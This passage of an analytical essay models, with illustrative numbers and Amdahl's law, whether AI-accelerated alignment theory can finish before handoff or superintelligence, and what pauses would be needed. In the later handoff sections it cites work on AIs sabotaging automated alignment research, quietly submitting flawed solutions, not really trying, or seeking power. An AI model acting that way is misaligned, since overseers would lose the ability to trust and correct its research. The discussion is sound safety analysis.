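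## The lag argument worked through with numbers

In its simplest form, the lag argument compares the years that theory needs with the years that are left, and treats both as fixed. If AI can do some of the theory, the years needed depend on when AI help arrives and how much of the work it can speed up. A small model shows which of these matters more. Its inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much alignment theory remains. The dates are close together because the lag argument relies on that case.

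### The formula

Let R be the work left, in years at today's human pace. AI starts to help in year A. From then on it speeds up a share f of the remaining work by a factor of s, and people do the rest at their usual pace. (In the formula for supervised research, f stood for the time people spend checking.) Theorists finish in year

A + (R − A) × [(1 − f) + f/s]

Suppose R is 20, A is 2 and s is 30. People do two years of work before AI can help, which leaves 18. If f is 0.9, AI does 16.2 of those years of work in about half a year, and people take 1.8 years to do the rest, so the work is finished in year 4.3. If f is 0.5, AI does nine years of work in less than four months, but people take nine years to do the rest, so the work is finished in year 11.3.

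Suppose also that human-level AI arrives in year 2, handoff follows in year 3 and superintelligence in year 3.25. Without AI, theorists would finish in year 20. AI help saves them between 8 and 16 years, and they still miss all three deadlines.

To finish before superintelligence, theorists would need a pause of about 1.1 years before handoff if f is 0.9, or 8.1 years if f is 0.5.

The value of 30 for s matches Greenblatt and Stastny's guess about how fast human-level AIs might run. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts a similar speed-up for coding, 20 to 32 times, once AI can do all of it. One of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives a median estimate of about two for the current speed-up.

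There is less evidence for the value of f. Anthropic's agents did well on alignment failures that benchmarks can measure, but *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) cautions that this success may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The value might be 0.9 for a theory that consists mostly of proofs and experiments, and 0.5 for one that depends on choosing definitions, which is the kind of conceptual work Carlsmith thinks people will find hardest to evaluate.

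### Why the share matters more than the speed

If f is 0.5, making AI ten times faster, which raises s from 30 to 300, moves the finish from year 11.3 to year 11.0, about three months earlier. Infinitely fast AI would save another eleven days. But if s stays at 30 and f rises from 0.5 to 0.6, theorists finish 1.7 years earlier.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the job is accelerated, the whole job can't speed up by more than 1/(1 − f), however fast that part becomes. The limit is ten times if f is 0.9 and twice if f is 0.5. The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies this principle to forecasts of automated AI research, so the slow parts of a job could delay superintelligence as well as alignment theory.

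Theorists would need f to be at least 96% to finish before superintelligence without a pause. That would leave at most about eight months of the remaining 18 years of work for people to do.

Some of the slow work may not be intellectual. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper, disputes the idea that most alignment research will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months once AI is good enough. It argues that progress depends mainly on building institutional capacity. If so, smarter AI would raise s but have little effect on f, and people could prepare better by building that capacity before year 2.

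The share isn't fixed. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland points out that AI companies with vast AI labour could move to research that needs more labour and less computing power. Theorists could likewise choose questions that suit AI. This would save years if those questions were just as useful, but theorists might also finish a theory of something that doesn't matter.

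### A smaller theory for handoff

Suppose the smaller theory that people need by handoff would take six years at today's pace, and four years of that work remain when AI starts to help. If f is 0.9, theorists finish in year 2.5, about six months before handoff. If f is 0.5, they finish in year 4.1, about 13 months after handoff. To finish by handoff, they need f to be at least 0.78.

The smaller theory may be harder to speed up, because much of it concerns how to judge research that nobody can check, and AI helps least with that sort of work. Theorists finish a six-year theory with f at 0.5 in year 4.1, only slightly before they would finish a 20-year theory with f at 0.9, in year 4.3.

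A larger theory delays theorists much more when f is low. If Yudkowsky's 30 years were the right value for R, theorists would finish in year 5.6 with f at 0.9 and year 16.5 with f at 0.5. Going from 20 years of work to 30 delays them by 1.3 years when f is 0.9 and by 5.2 years when f is 0.5.

### Letting AI finish the work after handoff

The calculation so far assumes that people keep doing their share of the work until the end. After a full handoff, AIs could do all of it. At 30 times human speed, they would do 7.5 years of work in the three months before superintelligence.

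That leaves 10.5 of the 18 years of work to do before handoff. This takes 1.4 years with f at 0.9 and 5.4 years with f at 0.5. One year is already available between human-level AI and handoff, so the pause has to last about 4 months in the first case and 4.4 years in the second.

| Case (s = 30 unless stated) | f = 0.9 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| R = 20: finish | Year 4.3 | Year 11.3 |
| R = 20: pause needed to finish before superintelligence | 1.1 years | 8.1 years |
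| R = 20, s = 300: finish | Year 3.9 | Year 11.0 |
| R = 6: finish, with handoff in year 3 | Year 2.5 (in time) | Year 4.1 (late) |
| R = 20, AI does all the work after handoff: pause needed | 4 months | 4.4 years |

A company with a lead of a few months might manage a 4-month pause but not one of 1.1 years. The longer pauses would probably need an agreement between governments. The ten-year delay to superintelligence in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would be long enough for a pause of either 4.4 or 8.1 years.

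The drawback is that nobody checks the last 7.5 years of work, which is 42% of what remained when AI help began. The AIs could shorten the pause further by doing the easily accelerated work first and leaving the rest until after handoff. The pause would then be zero if f were 0.9 and about ten months if f were 0.5. But almost all their unsupervised work would be the kind that had needed human judgement, such as choosing definitions.

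Bowkis and colleagues distinguish three ways in which automated alignment research could fail. The AIs might sabotage it, find no solution, or produce a convincing solution with errors that nobody notices. People would know if the AIs had found no solution, but in the other two cases the theory would appear to be finished on time.

A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* says that for a full decision-handoff to go well, the AIs would probably have to be wise and competent even at open-ended work that is extremely hard to check, really try to do that work, and not seek power for themselves. The commenter suspects that competence and effort may be bigger obstacles than power-seeking. An AI that passes every test for scheming could therefore still waste the 7.5 years.

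The AIs might also work much faster than 30 times human speed by then. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that events could go "wildly, wildly faster" after handoff. If the AIs worked at 65 times human speed, theorists would need no pause even with f at 0.5. But faster AIs would probably also build superintelligence sooner, and if it arrived in half the time, they would have to work twice as fast to do the same amount of theory.

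### What the model leaves out

The formula puts no limit on how much faster a large AI workforce can go. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work, do the parts at the same time and put the results together. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in that order, probably several times over.

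Suppose theorists need ten rounds of proposing a definition and finding its flaws, and each round takes at least three months. Then they can't finish before year 4.5, whatever f and s are. AIs that think faster might shorten each round, but running more copies of them wouldn't. Copies also tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

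Sequential work could delay superintelligence too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* is by forecasters who, until recently, left out the time developers need to retrain models with new algorithms. One of them now gives a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks will put at least six months between full coding automation and AI that matches top experts. Theorists gain from such delays only if the bottlenecks slow capabilities research more than theory.

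R includes only work that turns out to be useful. If theorists took a wrong direction and had to redo nine of the 18 years, they would finish 1.2 years later with f at 0.9 and 4.7 years later with f at 0.5. This assumes they notice the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues count choosing research directions among the tasks that are hard to supervise, and they warn that most alignment research could be wrong at a given moment without anyone being able to tell.

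**Changes in the pace of work.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to go very fast for weeks or months once people can study the actual system. He thinks it would remain fast for about a year, return to its earlier pace for several years and then become very slow. If he is right, research in the first months of a pause would achieve much more than the formula implies, and research in the eighth year much less.

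The model also assumes that waiting does no harm. Bostrom counts the people who would die of disease and old age during a delay, assuming that aligned superintelligence could save them. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and usually finds that the best pause lasts months or a few years. Someone who gave more weight to future generations would accept a longer pause.

When superintelligence arrives in year 3.25, theorists have completed 58% of the 20-year project if f is 0.9, and 22% if f is 0.5. Both count as failures in the model, although AIs might be able to continue an unfinished theory.

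### Weighting the deadlines by probability

The model also assumes that everyone knows the dates. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow full coding automation within one year, and a 60% chance within three. Suppose that AI help with theory begins when coding is fully automated, and that the probability is spread evenly within the first year and within the following two.

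If f is 0.9, theorists finish the larger theory 2.3 years after AI help begins. Without any pause, they then have about a 50% chance of finishing before superintelligence, whereas with fixed dates they were certain to finish 13 months late. If f is 0.5, they need 9.3 years. Their chance of finishing in time is then below 40% on Lifland's odds, and we will use 10% as an illustration.

Suppose handoff comes four-fifths of the way from the start of AI help to superintelligence, as it does with the fixed dates. The chance of finishing the smaller theory before handoff is then about 80% if f is 0.9 and 46% if f is 0.5. With the fixed dates, the project was certain to finish 13 months late if f was 0.5.

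People also disagree about which deadline matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that theory has to be ready before human-level AI, in which case both projects are too late. Give a 50% chance to handoff, for which the smaller theory is enough, and a 30% chance to superintelligence, for which people need the larger one. If separate groups work on the two theories, the chance that the right one is ready in time is

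- f = 0.9: (0.5 × 0.80) + (0.3 × 0.50) = 55%
- f = 0.5: (0.5 × 0.46) + (0.3 × 0.10) = 26%

These figures depend on invented weights. Without a pause, the 20-year project looks worthless if the dates are fixed, but uncertain dates give it some chance of success, which a funder has to compare with what the same people could achieve elsewhere. With a 26% chance, theory would be the better choice if success did at least four times as much good as an alternative that was sure to work.

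A funder might also consider leverage, as Forethought recommends. The larger theory is ready only when superintelligence is slow to arrive. A commenter on the essay *Broad Timelines* thinks most people should focus on short timelines, partly because they are riskier and easier to plan for. If the same were true of a fast transition to superintelligence, and work in that scenario did twice as much good, the 50% chance would be worth as much as a 33% chance. If work in the slower scenarios did twice as much good instead, the 50% chance would be worth as much as a 67% chance.

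Uncertainty also makes short pauses more valuable. With fixed dates and f at 0.9, a six-month pause would not let theorists finish the larger theory before superintelligence, because they need 13 months. With Lifland's odds, the same pause raises their chance of finishing in time from 50% to about 57%.
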